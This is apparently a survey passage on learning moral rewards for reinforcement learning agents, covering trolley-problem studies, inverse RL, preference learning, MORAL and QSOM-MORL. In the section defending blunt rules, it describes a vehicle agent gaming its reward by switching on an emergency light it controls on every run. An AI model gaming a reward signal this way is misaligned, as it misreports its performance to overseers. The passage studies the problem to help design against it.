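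*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes a task reward that ignores harm to people, even though the agent can observe it. Its 98 simulated environments are variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley threatens several people and the agent can save them by sacrificing fewer. The agent observes where the people are, how many there are and whether anyone has come to harm. The standard task reward is −1 per step, 100 for reaching a goal and −100 if the agent itself is harmed, so an agent that reaches the goal in twelve steps scores 88 whether five people died on the way or nobody did. Rosen and colleagues deliberately separate the task from its morality, and they supply a moral cost that designers can add during training. Without that cost, giving the agent more detailed observations would not make its reward depend on harm to people.

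A missing observation requires a sensor or a richer state, while an ignored one requires a new reward function. The training log can help a designer tell which fault is present. When the vehicle cannot observe emergencies, the same act in the same recorded state earns −10 on some runs and 20 on others. Random events can also cause this variation, so it is only a hint. When the reward ignores emergencies, the act always earns −10, and this fault is easier to miss because the log looks normal.

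### When people accept a broken rule

All of this assumes that one act can deserve different rewards in different situations. If the reward is supposed to follow people's moral judgements, experiments can test that assumption, though they show only what people think is right.

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the rule against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person read about a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom, and judged whether various people could go ahead of it, such as a customer who had dropped his soup spoon or a traveller whose flight was leaving in 20 minutes. Across the 25 scenarios, the share of people who accepted cutting varied by degrees. A flat rule would have produced a near-unanimous "no" throughout, and a rule with one clean exception a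 sharp split.

Participants also rated how cutting would affect the people in the queue and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. The ratings of what would happen if everyone did it correlated most strongly with their verdicts. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* reports related evidence that people find this reasoning convincing for acts that do harm only when many people do them. This makes the missing-feature problem harder than in the park example. Sensors can detect an emergency but not what would happen if everybody jumped the queue, so a designer would have to build that calculation into the reward.

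*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) reports that people's acceptance of queue-jumping and property damage varied with the circumstances. Of 86 people, 4.65 per cent thought a traveller whose flight left in three hours could skip to the front of the queue, while 88.37 per cent thought a diabetic who urgently needed sugar could order without waiting. In another story, a stranger asks a man called Hank to damage his neighbour's property. Of 60 people, 3.33 per cent accepted Hank's breaking all the windows for 100 dollars, but 86.67 per cent accepted his painting over a mural by the neighbour's daughter when the stranger would otherwise kill Hank's son.

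These gaps of more than 80 percentage points do not isolate the effect of context, because the stories also differ in other details. The traveller is at an airport while the diabetic is at a deli, and one story involves a mural while another involves windows. The complete set of stories is better evidence because the researchers systematically varied the reasons, harms and benefits.

| Rule | Participants | Stories | Stories in which people tended to accept breaking the rule |
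|---|---|---|---|
| No cutting in line | 403 | 66 | 33 (50%) |
| No interfering with someone else's property | 360 | 54 | 11 (20%) |
| No cannonballing into a camp's pool | 149 | 28 | 14 (50%) |

A reward that always penalised breaking these rules would contradict the prevailing judgement in 58 of the 148 stories (39 per cent). This figure does not estimate how often such conflicts arise in ordinary life, because the researchers wrote the stories to find the rules' limits and all the participants lived in the United States.

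The pool rule is the most informative of the three because Jin and colleagues invented it, so participants could not have learned its exceptions from experience. Some participants read that the camp banned cannonballing because splashes ruined the children's art, while others read that the noise distracted the art class. Among those told that the ban protected the art, about 32 per cent accepted a jump by a girl so small that she made no loud noise but still made a big splash. Among those told that the ban was about noise, about 70 per cent accepted a jump by a girl escaping from a bee. To match such judgements, a reward would need both the scene at the pool and the reason for the rule as inputs.

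### Which everyday acts need context most

A single reward for every situation comes much closer to working for some acts than for others. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. They asked about 15 kinds of behaviour, including laughing, kissing and eating, in 10 situations, including a funeral, a library and a party. Participants rated how appropriate each behaviour was in each situation. Some also said whether someone who disapproved would consider the behaviour vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense.

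The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in each complaint the behaviour alone did not explain. The figure was 9 per cent for vulgarity, 60 per cent for inconsiderateness and 79 per cent for lacking sense. A designer who wants to discourage vulgar behaviour could therefore mostly rely on one penalty per act. That would not work for inconsiderate behaviour, because laughing out loud is inconsiderate in a library but welcome at a party. Since many moral rewards are about effects on other people, their designers should be most concerned about the figure for inconsiderateness.

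Differences between societies were small by comparison, and people in different places largely agreed on which combinations were worse than others. Ratings also changed over time. In 22 societies with comparable surveys about twenty years apart, the rating for crying rose in every society, by an average of 0.56 on a six-point scale, while the average rating for flirting fell by 0.34. Most participants whose status was known were students, so the rating levels may not be typical of whole populations. Even so, a penalty for crying that was accurate in 2003 would now be too harsh.

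### One sacrifice in 42 countries

Trolley problems are less like daily life, but they let researchers hold the number of deaths constant and change how the deaths happen. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Each visitor decided what a man should do about a runaway railway car in three cases, shown in random order. In Switch, he can divert it from five people onto a side track, where it kills one. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and they survive only because the one person's body stops the car. In Footbridge, he can stop the car only by pushing a large person off a bridge.

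Averaged over countries, 81 per cent of respondents endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. A reward based only on the number of deaths would be the same in all three cases, so it would leave out whatever lowered endorsement by 30 percentage points between Switch and Footbridge. In Footbridge, about half the respondents would disagree with any single verdict.

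Willingness to sacrifice differed considerably between countries. It was higher in countries with more relational mobility, the sociological term for how easily people can leave old relationships and form new ones. The correlations, available for only 23 countries, were 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. Asian countries account for most of the pattern. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people avoid opinions that make them look untrustworthy. The correlations are consistent with that explanation but cannot establish it.

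The sample was far from representative, since 36 per cent of the visitors who described themselves were young, college-educated men. Such men may resemble one another across borders more than they resemble their compatriots, which would exaggerate the agreement. Later work still supports the shared order. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), ran related experiments in 45 countries and found that using physical force against the victim affected judgements in every cultural cluster. This effect was not strongly linked to how individualist or collectivist a culture was, so a designer should not expect a simple division between East and West to predict the right settings. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that indigenous participants from a remote valley in Papua favoured sacrifice for the greater good less than Canadians did.

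Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, found that English and Chinese participants were both more willing to flip a switch than to push someone, and that the Chinese participants were less willing than the English participants to flip the switch. It made no difference whether the people on the tracks would die or suffer severe but not life-changing injuries. However, the harm was reduced for both the one person and the five, so the trade-off was still one against five. The result therefore doesn't show that a reward can ignore how badly people are hurt.

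Together, these studies suggest that a reward could use the same features, such as physical force, everywhere, but would need local data to set the weight on each.

### In defence of the blunt rule

A park keeper might know all this and still prefer a flat ban on vehicles, because its results are predictable and nobody can argue their way into an exception. Research on human judgement gives this preference some support. Struchiner and colleagues found that a rule's text counted for more than its purpose when people decided whether someone had broken it, and that analytic conditions strengthened the text's influence.

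That result is hard to reconcile with the theory of Awad, Levine and colleagues, who propose that quick thinking applies rules and slow thinking finds the exceptions. Their own experiment does little to resolve the conflict, because asking people to consider the consequences first did not change the verdict in any of the 25 scenarios. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the questions asked. An ambulance driver can break the rule against vehicles and be right to do so, and designing a reward function requires knowing whether she was right.

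Szabo and Modgil would adjust the credence in each ethical theory to the context, but they also describe conditions that favour simple rules. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country, with time to save either an unconscious patient or a store of scarce insulin. The robot predicts that the blockade will last and saves the insulin. A fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end soon. A robot with the rule "go where someone is in immediate danger" would have saved the patient without forecasting anything.

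In the park example, the amount of error an exception can tolerate depends on how common emergencies are. Suppose the hospital vehicle recognises every real emergency but sometimes mistakes a linen run for one, perhaps because staff in a hurry have marked it urgent. If 10 per cent of runs are emergencies, the exception is better than the ban as long as the vehicle makes this mistake on fewer than about 22 per cent of linen runs. If 1 per cent are emergencies, the limit is about 2 per cent. The ban is therefore better when exceptions are rare and their signs are unreliable or easy to fake. It can also be better when people gain a lot from certainty, for example because parents let their children run about in a park that never has traffic. If that certainty is worth more than 2 per run, it outweighs the whole benefit of the exception when 10 per cent of runs are emergencies.

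The defence fails when exceptions are common or very harmful to miss, and when they are easy to recognise. It also does not cover every context-blind agent. People can predict what the vehicle trained on 40 per cent emergencies will do, but it will drive through the park even when it is carrying linen.

An agent can also exploit an exception. If the reward for entering depends on whether the emergency light is on, and the vehicle controls the light, the vehicle will learn to switch it on for every run. If 10 per cent of runs are emergencies, its recorded reward will be 20 each time, but the true average will be −7. The vehicle cannot exploit a flat penalty in this way. A designer who wants the exception should therefore tie it to something the vehicle cannot alter, such as the hospital's record of the call.

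## How can an agent learn a moral reward from what people do and choose?

Inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward function to people's behaviour, and preference-based reward learning fits one to their choices between pairs of behaviours. Neither method requires people to assign numerical rewards themselves. Few people could say how many points an ambulance should earn for driving into a park, but many more could drive one there when somebody was hurt, or watch recordings of two trips and say which driver did better.

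### From behaviour to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of what someone did, assumes they were following a good policy for some unknown reward function, and searches for that function. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems use this method to learn the values of the community they work in, much as children learn the values of the culture they grow up in.

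*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes. Each route has an efficiency score based on travel time and a sustainability score based on fuel. Both scores are negative because less time and less fuel are better.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
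|---|---|---|---|
| Through the city centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| By highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

A driver who cares twice as much about efficiency should take the highway, because the fuel it saves outweighs the extra time.

An observer cannot tell from her choice of the highway that she gives efficiency double weight. The highway loses 0.3 on efficiency and gains 0.8 on sustainability, so it is the better choice for anyone who weights efficiency less than about 2.7 times as much as sustainability, including people who do not care about time at all. If she takes a city route the next day that gains 0.3 on efficiency and loses 0.5 on sustainability, the observer learns that she weights efficiency more than about 1.7 times as much as sustainability. More trips can narrow the range further, but some uncertainty always remains, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy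 unchanged, and a reward of zero for everything makes all policies equally good and so fits any behaviour.

Behaviour also shows little about how people compare the options they reject. A person who always carries her garbage to the bin on the walk to work might think that hitting a passer-by is far worse than littering, or no worse, and her walks would look the same either way. If the bin were locked one day, an agent with a reward fitted to those walks would have to guess which of the remaining options was worse.

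Algorithms therefore need an extra rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. In maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common version, better behaviours are exponentially more probable:

P(A) ∝ exp(R(A))

Here A is a behaviour, a whole sequence of states and actions, and R(A) is its total reward. The full formula also includes the probability of any chance events. The algorithm looks for the reward function that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. Worse behaviours keep some probability, so one careless trip does not rule out a reward function that otherwise explains the driver's choices well. A reward of zero for everything no longer fits a driver who always takes the highway, because it makes both routes equally likely.

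### From choices to a reward

Preference-based reward learning asks people to compare behaviours, including bad ones. It usually assumes that their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose a learned reward starts out equal to the task returns from the walk to work, 2 for carrying the garbage to the bin and 6 for throwing it at the passer-by. The model then gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8 per cent, that a rater will prefer the bin. When the rater does prefer the bin, the training algorithm raises its reward and lowers the reward for throwing, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rater preferring throwing, here 98.2 per cent. Once the bin's reward is 3 higher, the model gives the rater's answer a probability of 95.3 per cent, and another identical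 answer changes the rewards only about a twentieth as much.

Only the difference between the two totals matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Comparisons can cover choices that behaviour doesn't show, because a rater can choose between littering and hitting somebody without doing either. But people have to answer questions to provide comparisons, whereas they produce behaviour anyway. Both kinds of evidence can also mislead because, as Deschamps and colleagues point out, observed preferences can differ from people's real ones.

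### Ethics shaping: ordinary conduct as a guide

Recordings of people doing exactly the agent's task are expensive to collect, so Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to avoid needing them. For a shopping robot, for example, it is hard to gather data on many people in a supermarket, but easier to gather data on people wandering around a shopping district. They assume that most human behaviour is ethical whatever its goal, and they treat a large departure from it as a sign that the agent is making a moral mistake.

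The agent keeps its task reward and receives an extra reward H for taking action a in state s:

- H = −c₁·D if the agent is more likely than people to take the action, and people almost never take it
- H = +c₂·D if the agent is less likely than people to take the action, and people nearly always take it
- H = 0 otherwise

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the agent's probabilities for all the actions in that state differ from people's. The designer still sets c₁, c₂ and the thresholds for "almost never" and "nearly always" by hand.

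In the first test, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk. The room contains 16 babies, five of them crying. The task reward is 20 for the milk and −1 for every other step, so all 48,620 shortest routes earn the same reward, however many babies the robot runs over. With ethics shaping, the robot ran over fewer quiet babies, comforted more of the crying ones and learned the task about as fast as without it. In two driving tests, agents trained with ethics shaping hit far fewer injured cats and rescued more elderly people stranded in traffic, with little change in the number of collisions.

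Wu and Lin simulated the human behaviour in their data with random walks that followed ethical rules. In the milk test, the rules applied 95 per cent of the time. The results are good evidence that an agent can recover such rules from data that contain them, but they are no evidence that ordinary human behaviour contains the right rules.

Assuming that an act is wrong because people almost never do it is reasonable for trampling babies, but less so for good deeds that most people don't bother with. Wu and Lin's method makes this problem worse because it exaggerates majorities. It converts counts of behaviour into probabilities with a formula that assumes each state has only one best action. Suppose a state has four possible actions, and three recorded people walk past a crying baby while a fourth stops to help. At the confidence setting Wu and Lin used, the formula gives walking past a probability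 of 99.7 per cent and stopping a probability of 0.3 per cent. An agent that learned to stop would probably breach the "almost never" threshold and lose reward, even though a quarter of the people did the same.

### MORAL: several demonstrators and one user

People who behave differently may all have good reasons. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) therefore learn a separate reward from each demonstrator and then ask a user how to weigh the rewards.

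An agent can learn a moral reward from demonstrations through adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains two neural networks against each other. The first network chooses actions, and the second classifies actions as either the first network's or the demonstrator's. The first network earns more reward when the second misclassifies its actions as the demonstrator's. By the end of training, the second network contains an estimate of the demonstrator's reward function.

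The agent then trains on a weighted sum of the learned rewards. From time to time, the algorithm shows the user two of the agent's recent attempts and asks which is better. It keeps a probability for every possible set of weights w and updates it after each answer:

P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × …

Each probability on the right, apart from the starting belief P(w), comes from the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the algorithm starts with equal probabilities that a user weights helping at 0.8 and cleaning at 0.2, or the reverse. One attempt scores 3 for helping and 1 for cleaning, and the other scores 1 and 2. A user who favours helping has an 80 per cent probability of choosing the first attempt, and a user who favours cleaning has a 40 per cent probability. If the user chooses the first, the probability that they favour helping rises from a half to two thirds. The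 algorithm picks pairs of attempts for which either answer would rule out many possible weights.

In one test of MORAL, an agent has 75 steps to fight a fire and rescue six people. The designer's reward covers only the fire, so the agent has to learn about rescuing from 50 demonstrations. After 25 answers to comparison questions, it saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 for fighting the fire. After 1,000 answers, an agent trained with an older method, which learns a single reward from comparisons alone, saved 5.62 people but scored only 12.3 for the fire. This comparison favors MORAL, which also learned from the demonstrations and the designer's reward.

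In a larger test, an agent delivers packages among people who need help, dirty tiles and breakable vases. One demonstrator helps people, another cleans tiles, and both avoid the vases. Peschl and colleagues simulated a malicious user who always preferred the attempt that broke more vases. After 25 of these choices, the agent broke fewer vases than at the start. The user could only change the balance between the two demonstrators' rewards, and both rewards discouraged breaking vases.

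Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that this protection holds only if every reward in the sum leads to safe behaviour, and Deschamps and colleagues note that it has no formal proof. The test also left out the designer's reward for deliveries, which is unaffected by broken vases. In the main experiment, which included that reward, agents tended to break more vases when the user cared more about deliveries. A malicious user of the full system might therefore get many vases broken just by asking for fast deliveries.

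The restriction also applies to well-meaning users, who can mix the demonstrators' rewards but cannot add a concern that no demonstrator had. It is also unclear how well real users would do, because programs produced all the demonstrations and answers. When Peschl and colleagues made 10 per cent of the answers random, the agent's behaviour matched the intended preferences much less closely.

### What a value means and how much it matters

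Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues split the learning problem in two to make the agent's values explicit. A weight of 0.7 on one demonstrator's reward does not show which values the agent is following. The first task is to learn what each value means in a particular domain, which they call its grounding. For a driver, the grounding of sustainability might be a score for fuel use. The second task is to learn a person's value system, which is how much weight they give to each value. Two drivers who agree about which route uses less fuel may still disagree about whether the saving is worth ten extra minutes.

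The tasks use different evidence. The algorithm learns the groundings from experts, who compare behaviours with respect to one value at a time and report how much better one is on a scale from 0 to 1. Knowing only which behaviour is better would not be enough to weigh one value against another. For instance, knowing that the highway is more sustainable doesn't show whether the saving makes up for the lost time. Experts who cannot give exact answers could rate each behaviour on an ordinary scale, and the algorithm could convert the ratings.

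The algorithm then keeps the groundings fixed and learns a person's weights from their behaviour. It starts with initial weights, computes the resulting policy, and counts how often that policy takes each action in each state. If the counts differ from the person's, it adjusts the weights and repeats the process.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this in two simulated worlds. In the first, a firefighter in a burning building has two values. Professionalism means following good firefighting practice, and proximity means saving as many lives as possible even under hard conditions. The score for an action depends on the situation, as these examples for a firefighter who knows little about the building illustrate:

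| Action | Situation | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate people | Low fire | 0.8 | 1 |
| Evacuate people | High fire | 0.4 | 1 |
| Evacuate people | Nobody left inside | −1 | −1 |
| Prepare equipment | Equipment not ready | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Prepare equipment | Equipment already ready | −1 | −1 |

The algorithm learned these scores from 10,000 comparisons. For every set of weights tested, the learned scores ordered pairs of behaviours correctly at least 98.7 per cent of the time. The algorithm then recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within 0.002. Different weights led to different behaviour. A firefighter that weighted only proximity averaged 3.5 on proximity and 4.2 on professionalism, while one that weighted only professionalism averaged 2.9 and 4.9.

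Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that evacuating people is less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building, but their hand-written scoring formula subtracts 0.1 when the firefighter knows the building well. This may be a mistake. Either way, an algorithm that learns from comparisons based on the formula will reproduce the deduction.

The second world is a road network of 714 segments based on part of Shanghai. Drivers care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Each value depends directly on one measured cost, so the groundings were easy to learn here, and the learned scores ordered every test pair correctly. The weights were harder to learn than the groundings.

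| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Pairs of routes in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |

The driver in the second row does not care about sustainability, yet the algorithm gave sustainability a weight of 0.15. The learned policy still matched the driver's route choices. In this network, roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so a driver who wants to save time chooses much the same routes as one who wants to save fuel.

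The mistake would matter in a town where a slower road can save fuel. Suppose one such road adds 0.5 in time and saves 3 in fuel, with no difference in comfort. The real driver would refuse it, because she would lose 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.34 and gain nothing she cares about. An agent with the learned weights would take it, because it would gain 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 and lose only 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.23. Nobody could have predicted this disagreement from her trips in the first city.

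These results come from very favourable conditions. Every simulated agent shared the same groundings and made its choices with a weighted sum, exactly as the method assumes. When learning the weights, the algorithm also had each agent's complete policy, whereas a real application would have only a sample of trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say they have yet to try the method on real data about sequences of decisions.

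The method's groundings capture how the situation changes what serves a value. For example, evacuating people counts as less professional when the fire is fierce. But each person's weights stay the same everywhere, so the method misses changes in a person's priorities from one situation to another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe drivers who usually prefer efficiency but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas, and they leave this case to future work. Given such a driver's trips, the current algorithm would try to fit one set of weights to all of them, and those weights might be wrong both in densely populated areas and elsewhere.

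### The Ethical Decision Head

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, used preferences from real people, but only two of them. Their system is meant to take over a self-driving car when braking can no longer prevent a crash, and to choose whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers wrote 200 crash scenarios, each involving a single decision, and described each with 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction. The numbers match the features of a driving simulator called CARLA, but the researchers did not simulate any driving in it.

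The two raters came from a college population and had no formal training in ethics. They picked the more ethical response from each pair, and a Bradley–Terry model turned their choices into a reward. This learned reward made up 70 per cent of the agent's total reward, and a hand-written safety reward made up the rest.

Mbrice and colleagues judged the agent's choices against a codebook they wrote, whose utilitarian rule is to choose the action that causes the fewest pedestrian casualties. By that rule, the right action was to swerve left in 100 scenarios, stay on course in 60 and swerve right in 40. The agent trained on human feedback chose correctly in 42.5 per cent of the 40 test scenarios. An agent that always swerved left would have been right in half of the full set. When the researchers removed the human feedback and used only the reward from the environment, accuracy peaked at 90.3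 per cent.

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice and inaction to redirecting harm, and that the agent learned this preference faithfully, but their experiment doesn't establish this. The 42.5 per cent measures agreement with the codebook. A low score could mean that the agent learned from its raters an ethic that differs from the codebook's, or that it learned very little from them. To tell which happened, the researchers would need to compare the agent's choices with new answers from the same two raters, and they report no such test.

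Some of Mbrice and colleagues' own results favour the less interesting explanation. Across the 200 scenarios, the agent sometimes swerved right but never left. Neither a taste for self-sacrifice nor a dislike of intervening obviously explains this difference. The researchers also report that the learned reward overfitted to noise in the preferences, which is hard to reconcile with faithful learning. They acknowledge that two raters are too few to support claims about people in general.

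They trained a second agent on a rule they call Kantian: always stay on course. The agent learned this, but because the correct answer never changed, they rightly treat the result only as a check that the training software worked.

### Situations missing from the data

An agent that can observe everything relevant may still learn nothing about a situation that its data leave out. Take the hospital vehicle at the park gate, and suppose that its reward for driving in is

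R = −10 + b·E

where E is 1 in an emergency and 0 otherwise. The right value of b is 30, which makes the reward for an emergency entry 20. If every recorded trip was a linen run, then E was always 0 and b never affected anything in the data. A value of 0 fits the recordings exactly as well as 30 does, and a million more linen runs would not change that. The value that the algorithm settles on will depend on technical details such as where it started. If it starts at 0 and stays there, the vehicle will leave patients in the park.

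Ethics shaping has a more predictable gap in states that no one in the data visited. The formula treats every action there as equally probable, so none counts as one that people "almost never" or "nearly always" take. The extra reward is then zero, and the agent pursues only its task.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that comparisons can sometimes determine the reward for behaviours that nobody compared. If the reward is a weighted sum of a known number of features, exact comparisons among a set of behaviours numbering one more than the features can be enough to determine it for every behaviour. Their road network has three features, so four well-chosen routes would be enough in principle, though the experiment used 7,000 comparisons. The features must vary enough across those behaviours for the algorithm to separate their effects, and they don't when every trip is a linen run. The result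 also doesn't apply to the firefighter's scores, which are not a simple weighted sum of the features because the value of preparing equipment depends on whether it is ready.

A learned reward can also predict choices accurately and still be useless for training. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) used a smaller version of the firefighter world and fitted rewards to a fixed set of comparisons that recorded only which option was better. The rewards correctly predicted 91.5 per cent of the simulated agents' choices in held-out pairs. But the policies trained on those rewards scored 0 on hypervolume, which measures how good a range of trade-offs a set of policies offers. Policies trained on the true reward scored 40.5. The test pairs came from the same source as the training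 pairs, whereas an agent in training tries new behaviours and settles on any that the reward overrates.

The problem largely disappeared when the algorithm kept asking for comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour. The rewards then predicted 96.8 per cent of choices, and the hypervolume rose to about 39. But the comparisons can still cover only what the agent has tried. In the delivery world, the older method that learned from comparisons alone did not learn to avoid breaking vases in two of three settings. Peschl and colleagues suspect that the agent so rarely produced an attempt with few broken vases that the simulated user hardly ever had one to choose.

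## How can an agent ask people to settle conflicts between values?

Comparisons of recorded behaviour may not cover every situation the agent meets. An agent already in use can fill some of the gaps by asking its user what to do when two values conflict and remembering the answer. To do this, it must first notice the conflict, which it can't do if its reward has already merged the values into one number.

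### Three options with the same average

In an invented example, an agent controls a household's heating on a cold January evening. The home battery is nearly empty, so any heating has to draw on the national grid. The agent scores each option from 0 to 1 for comfort and for ecology.

| Option | Comfort | Ecology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the whole house | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Heat the living room only | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
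| Leave the heating off | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

An agent that knows only the average has no basis for choosing between outcomes with the same average, even though the family would notice the difference. Rémy Chaput's doctoral thesis calls such cases collisions (Chapter 6, *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*). In its simplest example, satisfying two values at 0.5 each gives the same average as satisfying one completely and the other not at all.

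Using a different formula to combine the scores only changes which options end up tied. If the agent rates each option by its lowest score on any moral value, heating the whole house and leaving the heating off both get 0.2. If it weights comfort at 0.7 and ecology at 0.3, an option that scores 0.5 on both ties with one that scores 0.65 on comfort and 0.15 on ecology. Keeping a separate reward and Q-value for each moral value solves this problem. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a list of rewards to keep ethical trade-offs explicit.

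### Why weights are a poor way to ask

Many multi-objective methods keep the list and ask the user to weight each value. As with waiting and then littering on the walk to work, heating only the living room is a compromise that the January household cannot reliably ask for with weights. The best option jumps from no heating to heating the whole house as the comfort weight passes 0.5, and raising the weight from 0.6 to 0.9 changes nothing. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* (2025) lists the same problem, that weights do not correspond linearly to performance, among the limitations of methods that train one policy for one set of weights.

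Weights also have to change with the context. Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin (2023), in *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, mention people who cannot stand the cold and so might put their well-being before ecology in winter. Such people would have to foresee every such context and choose weights for it in advance. Chapter 7 of the thesis, *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, adds the philosophical objection that weights require moral values to be commensurable, so that enough of one makes up for a loss of another. A comfort weight of 0.6 implies that gaining 0.2 in comfort makes up for losing 0.3 in ecology, even if the user has never thought about it that way.

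One big advantage of weights is that a user who sets them once has given an answer for every situation, including ones nobody imagined. Chaput and colleagues give up this advantage in their system, QSOM-MORL, which asks the user to choose between concrete actions in the current situation and then say where else that choice should apply.

### Finding options worth offering

QSOM-MORL manages energy for buildings on a simulated smart grid, a local electricity network whose members can store power, share it and trade with the national grid. Each action consists of six amounts, such as how much energy to consume and how much to store. Because these amounts vary continuously, the system uses self-organising maps, neural networks that sort continuous data into a fixed number of types. This lets it keep an ordinary table of Q-values, with one Q-value per moral value in each entry.

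Before anyone uses the agent, it builds a stock of options in simulation, which Chaput and colleagues call the bootstrap phase. It takes an action it knows, changes the amounts slightly at random, and keeps the change if the result is better according to a set of weights called an exploration profile. With four moral values there are five profiles. One weights all four values at 0.25, and each of the others puts 0.9 on one value and about 0.033 on each of the rest. The designers choose these weights to find varied options, and the user never has to see them.

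The small weights also let the agent improve on the other values when comfort stays the same. Suppose the comfort profile contains an action that scores 0.8 for comfort and 0.3 for each of the other values, and the agent then finds a variant that scores 0.8 and 0.4. The weighted score rises from 0.75 to 0.76, so the agent keeps the variant. With weights of zero, the score would not have changed. Large enough gains on the other values can offset a small loss on the main one, although Chaput and colleagues say they cannot. A loss of 0.02 in comfort lowers the weighted score by 0.018, while a gain of 0.2 on each of the other three values raises it by 0.02.

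The agent also has to test its options equally. In an example from Chapter 6, an action that the agent has tried only once, in lucky circumstances, seems to score 1 on one value and 0.3 on another. It looks like a real alternative to a well-tested action that scores 0.8 and 0.7. If the first action's true scores are 0.75 and 0.3, it is worse on both values, and asking a user to choose between the two would waste their time. During the bootstrap phase, the agent therefore always picks one of the actions it has tried least often in the current situation.

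### Deciding when to ask

A raw Q-value means little to a user, partly because it grows during training. A Q-value of 6 is good if a perfect action would have reached 7 by then, but mediocre if a perfect action would have reached 11. The agent therefore keeps a second table of "theoretical interests", the Q-values its actions would have if every reward had been the maximum of 1. Dividing the real Q-value by the theoretical one gives a ratio between 0 and 1, about 0.86 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. The scores for the January household are these ratios.

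The user then sets an ethical threshold for each value. An action a is acceptable in situation s if

Q_k(s, a) / Q_k^th(s, a) ≥ ζ_k for every value k

where Q_k is the Q-value for value k, Q_k^th is the theoretical interest and ζ_k is the user's threshold. Users can also give several alternative sets of thresholds. The January household might accept "at least 0.7 for comfort and 0.5 for ecology, or at least 0.5 for comfort and 0.8 for ecology". None of its three options meets either condition. QSOM-MORL defines a dilemma as a situation in which no action is acceptable, so the agent has to turn to the family.

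On a mild afternoon with a full battery, heating the whole house might score 0.9 for comfort and 0.8 for ecology, so the agent would go ahead without asking. If the neighbours had thresholds of 0.5 for both values, heating the living room would be acceptable to them even in January, and their agent wouldn't ask either. Chapter 7 presents it as an advantage that the same situation can be a dilemma for one user and not for another.

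An earlier definition treated a situation as a dilemma whenever the Pareto front contained more than one action. Every situation in the first experiments met this definition. An action that scores 0.9 on all four values does not dominate one that scores 0.900001 on the first and 0 on the others, so the agent would have asked its user to choose between them.

Thresholds solve this problem but reintroduce collisions. When several actions are acceptable, the agent takes the one with the highest total score across the values. With two values and a threshold of 0.5 for each, it cannot distinguish an action that scores 1 and 0.5 from one that scores 0.5 and 1. This is less serious than in the original case because the user has said that both actions are good enough.

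### Storing the family's answer

When the agent has to ask, it first shortens the list of actions. It removes every action that another action dominates, then removes near-duplicates, which are actions whose six amounts all differ by less than 3 per cent. For example, the January household's agent would drop a version of the living-room option that used 1 per cent less power.

The family chooses to heat the living room. It then defines a context by setting a lower and an upper limit for each thing the agent observes. If the agent observes only the time, the outdoor temperature and the battery, the family might choose 6 p.m. to 11 p.m., −10°C to 5°C, and a charge of 0 to 20 per cent. At 8 p.m. the next day, it is −2°C outside and the battery is at 10 per cent. No action is acceptable, but the situation falls within all three ranges, so the agent heats the living room without asking. At 7 a.m.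 the following day, the time is outside the range, so the agent asks again.

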